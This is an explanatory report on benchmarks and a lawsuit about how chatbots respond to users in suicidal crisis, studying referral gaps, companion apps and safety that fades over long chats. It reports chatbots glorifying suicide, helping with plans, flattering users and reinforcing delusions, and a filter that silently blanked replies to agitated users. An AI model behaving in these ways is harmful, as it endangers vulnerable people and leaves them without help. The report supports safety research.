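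Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria. An AI model drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added 1,731 of their own and gave each one a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. The score is the share of the weight that the reply earns:

**Score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria**

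A model's overall score is its average over all 718 conversations and three separate runs. For the student's last message, an invented list might look like this:

| Criterion | Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that she has a suicide plan and a day | Identification | 18 |
| Urges her to contact 988 now | Resources | 20 |
| Suggests a way to get through tonight | De-escalation | 12 |
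| Responds with warmth | Compassion | 6 |
| Does not lecture her | Avoiding moralising | 4 |

A reply that meets every criterion except the one about 988 earns 40 of the 60 points, or 67%. The real lists also draw on two other dimensions, avoiding harmful content and including a disclaimer that the chatbot is not a clinician.

Three AI models judge each criterion, and the majority decides. Rein and colleagues compared the panel's judgments with those of three clinicians on replies to 75 of the conversations. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.73 between the panel and individual clinicians and 0.64 among the clinicians themselves.

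### Better at restraint than at action

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and the worst, Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.2%, largely because it often failed to recognise that the user was in crisis. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 76.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 68.9%. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria. The median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations.

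The averages conceal large differences between the dimensions:

| What the criteria ask for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifying the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation (practical steps to reduce distress) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
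| Disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models did best on criteria they could meet by leaving something out. Several met more than 85% of the compassion criteria but fewer than half of the de-escalation criteria. Mpathic's clinicians noticed a similar pattern in their role plays. According to GeekWire, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the best model at avoiding harm, but the evaluators found it was not always proactive enough.

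The disclaimer figure is the least worrying of the low figures. The software that drafted the criteria included a disclaimer in every list, whether or not the situation called for one, and a user in danger probably needs a disclaimer less than anything else in the table. Excluding disclaimers raises the models' scores by no more than four percentage points and doesn't change their ranking.

Average scores hardly varied between users who were thinking about harming themselves (70.5%), planning it (70.0%) and acting on it (71.9%). Each list covers what its own situation requires, so the models fell about as far short in the most urgent conversations as in the others. Sentio University's *New Sentio Research* describes a chatbot that became less likely to invite users to keep talking as they disclosed more suicide risk.

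Rein and colleagues rescored one run of every model with a panel that contained no Meta model, and the same five models came top in the same order. This check matters because one of the three original judges was a Meta model, which might have given the winner an advantage, as Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025.

Reply length is a more serious problem for the ranking. A typical reply from Muse Spark 1.2 was 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment probably goes too far, since a helpline number and a safety plan take up space. But the scoring also doesn't penalise replies that are too long to take in, and someone whose thoughts have narrowed to escaping pain may not get through 747 words.

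### What the recognition-action gap contains

DistressBench also measures the recognition-action gap. Rein and colleagues count a conversation as recognised if the reply meets every identification criterion. The gap is the share of those conversations in which the reply fails at least one resources criterion, such as naming the right crisis service or a safety step that the clinician asked for:

**Gap = recognised conversations that fail a resources criterion ÷ all recognised conversations**

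Across all models and runs, chatbots recognised a crisis in 36,337 conversations but failed a resources criterion in 12,824 of them, a gap of 35.3%. The gap ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst. In the invented example, the reply without 988 counts towards the gap even though it scores 67%.

The figure leaves out conversations in which the model failed to recognise the crisis. Models fully recognised the crisis in about 68% of the roughly 53,500 scored conversations that had both kinds of criteria. The gap therefore covers about 24% of the total, and in another 32% the model did not fully recognise the crisis.

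A reply can fail a resources criterion and still point the user to help. To find out how often that happens, Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 conversations from the gap:

| What the chatbot offered | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere in the conversation | 77.0% |
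| No route adequate to the risk the user had expressed | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

If the sample is representative, chatbots offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations they recognised (5.5% of 35.3%). In most of the 35.3%, therefore, the chatbot gave incomplete or generic advice, such as suggesting that the user talk to a friend when the clinician had asked for a specific crisis service. This is a much milder failure than the 35.3% figure suggests, but it can still matter a great deal to a user who plans to die by suicide that night.

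Some of the omissions may not be failures. In 25 of the 120 sampled multi-turn conversations, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier and did not repeat it in the final reply. The scoring counts this as a miss, but a user who has already refused to phone a helpline might not want the suggestion repeated.

The breakdown of the 200 is less certain than the gap. A language model did the first round of coding, and one of the researchers checked 20 conversations. Their codes nearly always matched on whether the chatbot had offered a route, but matched on whether the danger was imminent in only 14 of the 20. In the other six, the researcher coded the danger as imminent and the model did not. Since a person in imminent danger needs more than a general suggestion, the 8.0% may be somewhat low.

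The gap is more reliable. Rein and colleagues calculated a gap of 38.0% from the clinicians' marks on the comparison sample, against 38.6% from the AI judges' marks. The gap was nearly the same for the shortest quarter of replies (36.5%) as for the longest (33.7%), so reply length distorts the ranking of the models much more than the gap.

All the conversations are in English, and the criteria for resources assume US services, so a good score does not show that a chatbot would give the right helpline number to someone in Kenya. The users are also fictional, with scripts fixed in advance, so the conversations cannot show whether a real person would get angry at a clumsy reply or call the number.

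It is also uncertain how closely the score reflects a reply's overall quality. Clinicians marked some replies against the criteria and said whether they would be willing to send them. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, and those they would not send met 58.2%. The difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send.

### A filter that fell silent

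One model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, sometimes failed in a different way. Its final reply was empty in 162 of 2,154 attempts (7.5%), including all three runs of 46 conversations. The empty replies arrived in a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 16.8 seconds for replies with text, and they recurred at exactly the same points, which suggests that an automatic filter was blocking the exchange.

The filter did not follow suicide risk:

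| Category of conversation | Empty final replies |
|---|---|
| Steadily rising agitation | 34.2% |
| Distress triggered by trauma | 20.7% |
| Uncontrolled anger | 15.3% |
| Psychosis | 13.0% |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.8% |
| Suicide planning and preparation | 0.8% |

Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter responded to agitation and hostility instead of danger, so agitated users got no reply while users with suicide plans got an answer. Their other figures complicate this account. Each conversation also has a label for how far the user had gone, whatever its category. The filter blocked 17.8% of attempts at the planning stage and only 2.4% at the ideation stage. About two-thirds of all blank replies came when a user was planning some kind of harm. The filter let through nearly every conversation whose main subject was a suicide plan, but it often blocked people in other categories who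 were also planning harm.

In either case, this is bad for the user, who has disclosed something painful and received nothing back. A benchmark that treats every refusal as safe would count all 162 blank responses as successes.

Rein and colleagues reached the model through an intermediate service and could not tell whether the filter was Anthropic's or that service's, so people who use the Claude app may never encounter it. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 returned blank replies in only 1.7% of attempts, which explains why its overall score is higher. On the 668 conversations that both versions answered, the newer one scored slightly lower, at 72.6% against 74.9%.

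### General assistants and companion apps

DistressBench gave each model a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, but the public uses finished products, which add their own instructions, characters and filters. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested these products with a benchmark called MIRROR-Eval. One member of the team works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the rest work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

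Researchers held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with four general assistants and two companion apps, using their public interfaces. The assistants were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The companion apps were Replika and Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. On Character.AI, the researchers tested a best friend, a therapist and a "Bully Cheerleader", all running on the same default model. Another language model played six users in suicidal crisis, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each user had two versions, one thinking about suicide and one planning it.

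The clearest difference was in referrals. The table shows the share of conversations in which the chatbot referred the user to crisis or mental health services at least once in the 20 turns:

| | Ideation | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| General assistants | 82.9% | 96.7% |
| Companion apps | 5.4% | 17.9% |

Companion apps and general assistants both made more referrals once the user had a plan, but more than four in five companion-app conversations about a suicide plan still contained no referral. The companion apps did offer sympathy, and at the ideation stage they showed nonjudgmental listening about 60% as often as the general assistants.

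The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, also counted instances of nine harmful behaviours, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs, presenting suicide as peaceful or claiming to replace professional care. It found an average of 15.1 per conversation in the companion apps and 5.0 in the general assistants. One reply can contain several instances.

The companion apps did much worse at the planning stage, averaging about 19 harmful instances per conversation, compared with about 11 at ideation. Replika's average tripled, from 6 to 18. In 70.8% of the planning conversations, the companion app at least once glorified suicide, helped with the plan or supplied information about a method. In one of them, the simulated widow said she was about to act on her plan, and Replika replied that it sounded like a peaceful night for her and that it would be there whenever she needed to talk.

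In the eighth turn of another conversation, a simulated middle-aged man told Character.AI's "best friend" character about his preparations. A content filter interrupted only at the 18th turn. The conversation resumed one turn later, and the character went on narrating the man's plan.

The general assistants did not behave alike:

| Chatbot | Full recognition, ideation | Full recognition, planning | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
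|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.7% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Character.AI (range of three characters) | 61.7–88.3% | 16.7–28.3% | 85.0–92.5% |

Grok's result on this measure was similar to those of the companion apps (Replika's figure was 76.7%), although its maker offers it as a general assistant. Grok also did worse as the danger grew. At the ideation stage, 65% of its conversations contained at least five harmful instances, and at the planning stage all 60 did. GPT-5.5's share fell from 23.3% at ideation to 10.0% at planning.

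Recognising a crisis did not reliably lead to safe replies. Claude and Grok recognised the crisis about equally often at both stages, yet Grok was eight times as likely to produce a conversation with five or more harmful instances. Across the general assistants, the correlation between recognising the crisis and avoiding harmful replies was a weak 0.165, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was weak partly because these assistants recognised nearly every crisis, so recognition varied little. The transcripts are stronger evidence. When the simulated 13-year-old said that everyone would be better off without her, Grok gave her two crisis lines and, in the same reply, told her she was allowed to wish she could vanish.

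MIRROR-Eval relies on a single AI judge. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but Liao and colleagues do not report having people check the judge's labels against the transcripts. Only four of the six experts accepted the original definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that rose most in companion apps between ideation and planning. The team then revised that definition. The judge may also react more strongly when a user speaks explicitly about a plan. The judge is an OpenAI model and may favour OpenAI's replies, although Claude did better than GPT-5.5.

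These doubts apply more to the counts of harmful behaviour than to the referral figures. It is fairly easy to tell whether a reply mentions a crisis service, and the difference between 5.4% and 82.9% is too large to result from a biased judge. The users were all Singaporean, and some wrote in Singlish, so the exact rates may differ elsewhere.

### Reconciling the referral figures

A third test, which used different conversations and criteria, also found that models detect risk better than they act on it. For a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper, Kate Bentley and colleagues tested how safely ten general-purpose models respond to suicide risk. According to a summary by Rein and colleagues, the models did best at detecting risk, and none scored more than 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care.

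That seems inconsistent with the results for general assistants in MIRROR-Eval, which made a referral in 96.7% of planning conversations. Much of the difference probably comes from how strict the tests are. MIRROR-Eval requires only one referral in 20 turns. The working paper used the VERA-MH test, which Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe in *VERA-MH*. An AI judge answers up to 35 questions about possible faults, starting with the most serious in each of five dimensions, and a single fault denies a conversation the top rating in that dimension. A chatbot that gives a helpline number could still lose marks for how it does so, so a score of 30 does not mean that 70% of users received no referral.

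Together, the three tests suggest that general assistants usually mention human help at some point but often do it poorly. Many companion apps do not mention it at all.

The working paper is independent evidence in that it used other conversations, criteria and judges, but it is not independent of commercial interests. VERA-MH comes from Spring Health, a company that sells mental health care, and several of the working paper's authors helped to create the test. Spring Health reports that its own AI product first scored 76 on VERA-MH, above general-purpose models, and later reached 82. The rubric has some support from human raters. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a validation study by the same group (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), practising clinicians who used the rubric agreed with one another fairly well.

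### Why the right reply goes missing

A model might omit a step because it cannot produce it, because it was trained towards a different idea of good care, or because the surrounding product steers the conversation elsewhere.

For current general assistants, inability is the weakest of these explanations. At least one model on the market already meets 74.6% of the de-escalation criteria, compared with a median of 46.0%. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, though some still struggle with role play and creative writing about suicide.

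Rein and colleagues also tested whether models could tell a complete reply from an incomplete one. They paired replies that had failed a criterion with the clinicians' reference replies, which met it. They asked the model that had written the failed reply which of the two was better to send, without saying where either came from. In a second round, they showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it.

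The researchers weighted the results by the importance of the failed criteria. In 85.0% of cases, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but had not chosen it as the better message. In 4.1%, it could not tell which reply met the criterion. In most of the rest, it preferred the clinicians' version.

However, models sometimes can't write a good reply even when they can recognise one. The researchers took 300 conversations in which a model had preferred the clinicians' reply and named what its own was missing. They gave the model its explanation and asked for a new reply, which met the criterion its first reply had failed only 53.2% of the time.

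The experiment gives more support to the idea that models and clinicians apply different standards. In their written reasons, models openly defended 39.4% of the omissions involving resources, but only 5.3% of those involving compassion. They seem to treat a missing referral as a reasonable choice but coldness as a mistake. Models preferred the alternative reply 34.0% of the time when another model had written it, compared with 10.4% when clinicians had, so some of the disagreement was about style. A preference between two finished replies also does not show why a model left something out when it wrote the first one.

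The models' standard is not always wrong. DistressBench includes conversations about loneliness, grief and the fear of death, where a crisis line may be less useful than a good question. One clinician wrote each list of criteria and others reviewed it, so high agreement on whether a reply met a criterion does not show that every clinician would have chosen the same criteria. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) makes a related criticism, that most tests have concentrated on emergencies and measured success with broad criteria set in advance. OpenAI built its own benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts to cover a wider range of conversations. The company has an interest in how such tests judge its models, but the criticism is reasonable.

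The difference between OpenAI's standards and the clinicians' can explain some of the generic advice, but it does not excuse omissions when a user states a plan. OpenAI trains its models to refer anyone with suicidal intent to a helpline, so a reply that omits this referral breaks the company's own rule as well as the clinicians'. The difference also hardly explains the 8.0% of sampled conversations that offered no route to help adequate to the risk.

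Product design is the most plausible explanation for the companion apps' behaviour. Their makers build them to keep up a relationship or a story, and a referral interrupts both. In some Character.AI transcripts, the chatbot narrates a character's tender thoughts, as in a novel, while the user describes a plan. The three Character.AI characters come closest to an experiment, because they shared a model and differed in their framing. Changing the character altered the kind of harm much more than the amount. At the ideation stage, the bully shamed the user 4.6 times per conversation and the best friend almost never did. At the planning stage, harmful instances were most frequent with the best friend, at 21.2 per conversation.

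That result also suggests that framing was not the whole cause, because if it were, a kind character should have been safer than a cruel one. All three may have shared a deeper problem in the underlying model or in the app's general instructions, and Liao and colleagues say their data cannot separate these causes. Grok's results are another reason for caution, since a general assistant can do as badly as a companion app. A better test would be to run one model with and without a companion app's instructions and compare the replies.

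A product can also provide help that the chatbot's reply lacks. Belli and colleagues score only the chatbot's words, not pop-ups or any human help that the company arranges outside the chat. Even if a model never mentions a helpline, the product could still display one, as Claude's crisis banner does. Spring Health says its own system goes further and passes users at risk to a licensed clinician at any hour. That requires a staff of clinicians, which a general assistant with a billion users does not have.

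## Why protection comes late or weakens in long conversations

A chatbot that responds well to one alarming message can still fail to protect a user over hours or weeks of conversation. The first signs of danger may be too indirect to trigger a protective step, the model may behave less safely as the chat gets longer, or the signs may be spread over several chats that the system processes separately. These problems need different remedies. For example, lowering the threshold for intervention can catch a vague remark, but it doesn't help the system connect that remark to what the user says in a new chat.

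### Indirect signs

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied how chatbots respond at each stage of a developing crisis. The MIT Media Lab team started with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to serious harm. There were three cases each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The team used GPT-5 to turn each case into 120 variations with users of different ages, sexes, incomes and circumstances, making 2,160 scenarios.

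GPT-5 also wrote the users' messages, following clinical models of how each condition develops. The suicide scripts have three stages, from pain and hopelessness to being capable of an attempt. The homicide scripts have five, and the rest have four. Four models replied to the scripts, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged whether each reply made further harm more likely, less likely or neither. The chats averaged about 18 exchanges.

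GPT-5-mini classified 37% of the replies as harmful, and 54.8% of the harmful replies came in the first two stages. About 50% would fall there even if harm were spread evenly, because those stages make up half of all the stages in the scripts (12 of 24 across the six conditions). Archiwaranguprok and colleagues nonetheless take the 54.8% as a sign that models miss early warnings.

The share of harmful replies within each stage is more informative:

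| Stage | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 | Llama 4 Maverick | Euryale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| 2 | 12.7% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 35.2% | 30.8% | 60.9% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 31.7% | 25.5% | 60.5% |
| 5 (homicide only) | 7.9% | 47.7% | 34.4% | 86.5% |

Three of the four models improved steadily up to the fourth stage, as the danger became more obvious. Euryale, a model that people often use for role play, did badly throughout. The jump at the fifth stage is hard to interpret, because only the homicide scripts have a fifth stage, and those scripts were among the hardest for the models at any stage.

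The early figures may also be too high. GPT-5-mini judged the replies using a description of each scenario, including its expected ending, but without the earlier messages. A cheerful reply to a vague complaint looks worse when the judge has been told that the scenario ends in a death. The researchers did not check these judgements against those of clinicians.

Indirect signs can also appear late in a conversation. In the last stage of one suicide script, the user had set up automatic payments for the utility bills, written down passwords and put important papers in a folder for a niece. Gemma praised this as practical and brave. The message didn't mention dying, but a counsellor would probably recognise that the user was putting their affairs in order and ask why they were doing it now, and a chatbot could ask the same question.

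### How safe behaviour might fade

A chatbot can also notice the danger and respond properly at first, but later stop doing so. In August 2025, on the day the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, it said, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages eventually give an answer that breaks its rules. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Anthropic has described similar difficulties in keeping its models safe over a whole conversation.

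Nobody has fully established why this happens, but one likely cause is the accumulated context. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A message about suicide may be nearly all of the text in a new chat, but after several hundred messages it is a small part of a long exchange with its own jokes, pet names and shared beliefs. The most natural reply may then be one that continues in the same tone and keeps to the same beliefs. If the chat exceeds the model's length limit, the text the model receives may no longer include the user's first disclosure of suicidal thoughts.

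Another possible cause is chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that this process favours agreeable answers. Each reply builds on earlier ones, and *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language in chatbot conversations, describes how individually harmless replies can add up to reinforcement. It recommends monitoring the direction of the whole conversation as well as blocking particular outputs.

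Role play can have a similar effect even when the user isn't trying to trick the model. Once a chat has become a story, the model may treat a real disclosure as part of the plot. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, often justified harmful replies by classing the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role play. In one chat about whether the AI was sentient, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the narrative through the user's love. A user who believes the story may not notice that distinction.

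These explanations apply to the model that writes the replies. A separate classifier that checks each message on its own should work as well on the five-hundredth message as on the first, but it cannot detect a danger that builds up over many messages.

### Testing for decline

DistressBench is weak evidence for OpenAI's account. Rein and colleagues report an average score of 74.2% on conversations with one user message and 68.5% on those with several, but three user messages are too few to show much about long conversations. The longer conversations also cover different situations, which may be harder, and have different criteria, which may be more demanding.

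The scoring rule may also contribute to the gap between the two scores, since it ignores help offered only in earlier replies. When the researchers also credited the model's earlier replies, another 13.5% of criteria counted as met, which is more than the gap. This looser rule matched the clinicians' marks less well, but the clinicians had been told to grade the final reply. Rein and colleagues do not attribute the gap to a decline in the model's performance.

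The team tried to measure decline directly by having three clinicians rate 492 replies, turn by turn, on whether they were safe and whether they were fit to send. The clinicians agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. On the same conversations, they had reached 0.64 when checking final replies against specific criteria. The team withdrew the turn-by-turn ratings. This is a reason to doubt any study that relies on a general impression of where a conversation went wrong, including the MIT simulation, which relied on a single AI judge.

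Rein and colleagues also published 20 much longer transcripts, of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers pressured one of Google's smaller Gemini models. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often flattery or excessive agreement. Each label covers a whole transcript, so it does not show whether the failures came late. A model that gives 40 replies also has 40 chances to fail, so most transcripts could contain a violation even if the model was no worse at the end than at the beginning.

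The same difficulty affects *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which seems to measure decline. In this study, GPT-5.2 played 50 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Each conversation stopped as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary, such as promising that the user would definitely be fine, taking on the role of a therapist, presenting itself as the user's main support or approving of self-harm.

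When the simulated patients followed a fixed script, the chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations, on average at turn 9.21. When the patients adapted their messages to exploit each sign of weakness, the rate was almost the same, at 88%, but the chatbots crossed a boundary sooner, on average at turn 4.64. About half of the violations were excessive reassurance, and approval of self-harm was much rarer. Reassurance can still hurt people with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, because it relieves their anxiety briefly but makes uncertainty harder to bear.

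A late first violation does not prove that a chatbot has become less safe. If each reply had the same chance *p* of crossing a boundary, the chance of at least one violation in 20 turns would be:

**1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰**

With *p* at 9.8%, this gives 87.3%, the rate that Cheng and colleagues observed with the fixed scripts. In conversations that had a violation, the first would come at about turn 7 on average, even though the chatbot's protection had not weakened. The observed average of 9.21 is somewhat later, which suggests that the risk per reply rose during the chat. But the scripts began with everyday matters and became more demanding, so the patients' growing pressure could explain the rise. The adaptive patients drew violations in half the time, which suggests that pressure mattered more than length.

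A better test keeps the user's message the same and changes only how much conversation comes before it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on real chats from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages. At each user message, they gave the model being tested the original conversation up to that point and asked for the next reply. They never fed its replies back into the chat, so one bad answer could not cause the next.

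OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was then tested with earlier messages from the same chats added. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with no added messages and 41.1% with 350 added. It also became less likely to discourage violence and more likely to produce delusional content.

Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the same behaviour had already appeared in the chatbot's earlier replies, because the model might have been copying them. After this adjustment, every 100 added messages still raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and signs of attachment to the user by about six, and lowered discouragement of harm by about four. Flattery and similar behaviour showed no clear change, so growing flattery is a less likely explanation for the decline, although endorsing a delusion is also a form of agreement.

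DelusionEval is the strongest evidence that length itself weakens protection, but the finding is narrow. The conversations that test discouragement of self-harm came from only six people. The longest test used fewer conversations because each needed 350 earlier messages. Most of the earlier replies came from GPT-4o, and conversations with GPT-5.4 might never have reached that point. The AI judge also made mistakes. In earlier validation work, it agreed with human labels about 78% of the time.

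The effect is moderate compared with the differences between models. Without added messages, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 47.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 37.4% and GPT-4o in 30.0%. Even with 350 added messages, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm nearly twice as often as GPT-4o did without them. The remaining replies were not necessarily dangerous, since some messages in the test probably did not call for discouragement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by the same group, found that chatbots in the original chat logs discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases in which users expressed suicidal thoughts.

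The results of DelusionEval and the MIT simulation are compatible. As a crisis develops, the danger usually becomes easier to recognise, which improves the replies, but the accumulated conversation may make them worse. Most models improved overall in the MIT scripts, which had about 18 exchanges. Over hundreds of messages, the accumulated conversation may matter more, especially if the user has already stated the danger and has nothing more explicit to add. This possible decline in long conversations is one argument for break reminders.

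### Danger spread over separate chats

Suppose the student closes the chat after naming Thursday, opens a new one, and asks the chatbot to write a friendly note to her sister about looking after the cat. If the model reads only the new chat, she looks like someone going on holiday. Even a perfect detector would miss the danger, because the evidence is in the earlier conversation.

Many chatbots have a memory feature that carries information between chats, but it is usually meant for personalisation, so it might save the cat's name but not the student's plan. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate system for ChatGPT called "safety summaries". These notes record only facts that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, though OpenAI does not name it. ChatGPT is supposed to use a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. In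 the student's case, a note about Thursday could lead ChatGPT to ask about her plan before helping with the message to her sister.

OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a "limited time" but doesn't give a number of days. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised it on when to create a summary, how much earlier conversation to consider and how long that information should affect replies. If the period is too short, the chatbot could miss a crisis that returns after a month, but if it is too long, the chatbot could still treat someone with suspicion well after they have recovered.

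The company tested ChatGPT on difficult cases designed to imitate high-risk situations. It reported these improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The first row reflects the wider update, which also trained ChatGPT to recognise danger that builds up within a single chat. The gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of cases or from 60% to 90%, and a rise to 30% would still leave most users without the intended response. OpenAI also wrote the tests and chose the cases, so the results may not carry over to real conversations.

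In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an error can affect later chats. If a note records a novelist's plot or a friend's crisis as the user's own, ChatGPT may respond too cautiously to harmless requests, and the user may not know why. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats. That is reassuring for most users, but an average over ordinary conversations would barely reflect problems for the few people with a mistaken note.

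The summaries reduce users' privacy because a company keeps a record of some of the most sensitive things a person has ever typed, in a form easier to search and understand than the original chat. OpenAI's announcement does not explain whether users can read, correct or delete their summaries. Under its general policy, OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for permanent erasure within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons, but the announcement does not mention whether deleting a chat also deletes a summary based on it.

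Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a safety system for eligible companies and developers whose data OpenAI does not retain. The system does not cover people on the free or paid consumer plans, who are the most likely to confide in ChatGPT.

The summaries are probably worth having for suicide and threats to others, provided that OpenAI keeps them only briefly and lets users see them. A person who has disclosed a plan should not have to repeat it in every new chat to get a careful reply. But if OpenAI is secretive about how it handles the summaries, people could be less willing to make the disclosures the system depends on.

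### The Gavalas lawsuit

The best-known case of a chatbot allegedly failing to intervene over a long period is that of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025 after about two months of conversations with Google's Gemini. His father, Joel, sued Google in federal court in California on March 4, 2026. Google had not filed an answer as of April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, so the account of the chats below comes mainly from the family's untested allegations.

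The family alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love and that he had to lead a war to free Gemini. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* reports that, according to the complaint, Gemini also told him that federal agents were investigating him and that his father worked for a foreign intelligence service. The lawsuit describes a final four days of "violent missions", followed by Gemini encouraging him to kill himself. It also alleges that Gemini helped him draft a suicide note.

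His family alleges that nobody at Google intervened. The complaint, quoted in Fortune (2026), claims that there were "no safeguards at all" and that "no self-harm detection was triggered". Yet AI Law Wiki reports an allegation that his account set off 38 "sensitive query" flags for self-harm and violence without any intervention. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the flags were only logged and triggered no protective step. If so, the system detected warning signs, and the failure lay in how Google had designed it to respond.

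Google replied that Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, and that it had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". Google acknowledged that AI models are not perfect and said it would keep improving its safeguards. It also pointed to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test, but it released that model after Gavalas died. Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims* notes that Google did not address the claim that its escalation procedures had failed.

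Both sides could be right, since Gemini may have given the hotline number repeatedly while no person at Google reviewed the conversations. Gemini may also have returned to the story after each referral. In that case, its other replies worked against the safeguard, whereas in OpenAI's example the safeguard disappeared as the conversation grew. Someone who believes that federal agents are pursuing him and that his AI wife is waiting for him has little reason to call a crisis line.

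According to CBS News, the family's complaint alleges that Google built Gemini to "never break character" and to treat distress as "a storytelling opportunity". Google disputes the family's account of how Gemini works. The quoted passages don't show whether role play, accumulated context or something else caused the alleged behaviour. The complete logs could show how Gemini's replies changed over the two months, what it wrote immediately after each hotline referral and whether the 38 flags came early enough to matter.

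The family wants the court to make Google shut down a chat automatically when the system flags self-harm, and send crisis-level content to human reviewers. IBTimes UK reports that the family also wants a ban on presenting Gemini as a user's "soulmate" and on invented stories involving real places and targets. These bans would apply before anyone mentioned suicide. In this case, the alleged delusions came first, so a system that looked only for self-harm might have found nothing to flag until the final days.

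## Passing the user to a helpline or clinician

Google says that Gemini referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. To act on a referral, he would have had to end the conversation, call the hotline, wait for an answer and explain himself to a stranger. Forms of handoff differ mainly in how much of this work they leave to the user.

### From a number to a clinician

The weakest form is a phone number in the chatbot's reply, and the strongest is a clinician who already works for the service:

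| Form of handoff | What the user still has to do | Where people are likely to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the reply | Find it, call or text it, wait, explain everything again | The number is buried in a long reply or doesn't work in their country |
| Banner | Notice it, choose a service, make contact, explain again | They dismiss the banner, or it disappears before they are ready |
| One-tap call or chat | Tap, wait for an answer, explain again | They hesitate before tapping, or give up in the queue |
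| Live transfer | Agree to it and stay until a counsellor answers | They refuse, or leave during the wait |
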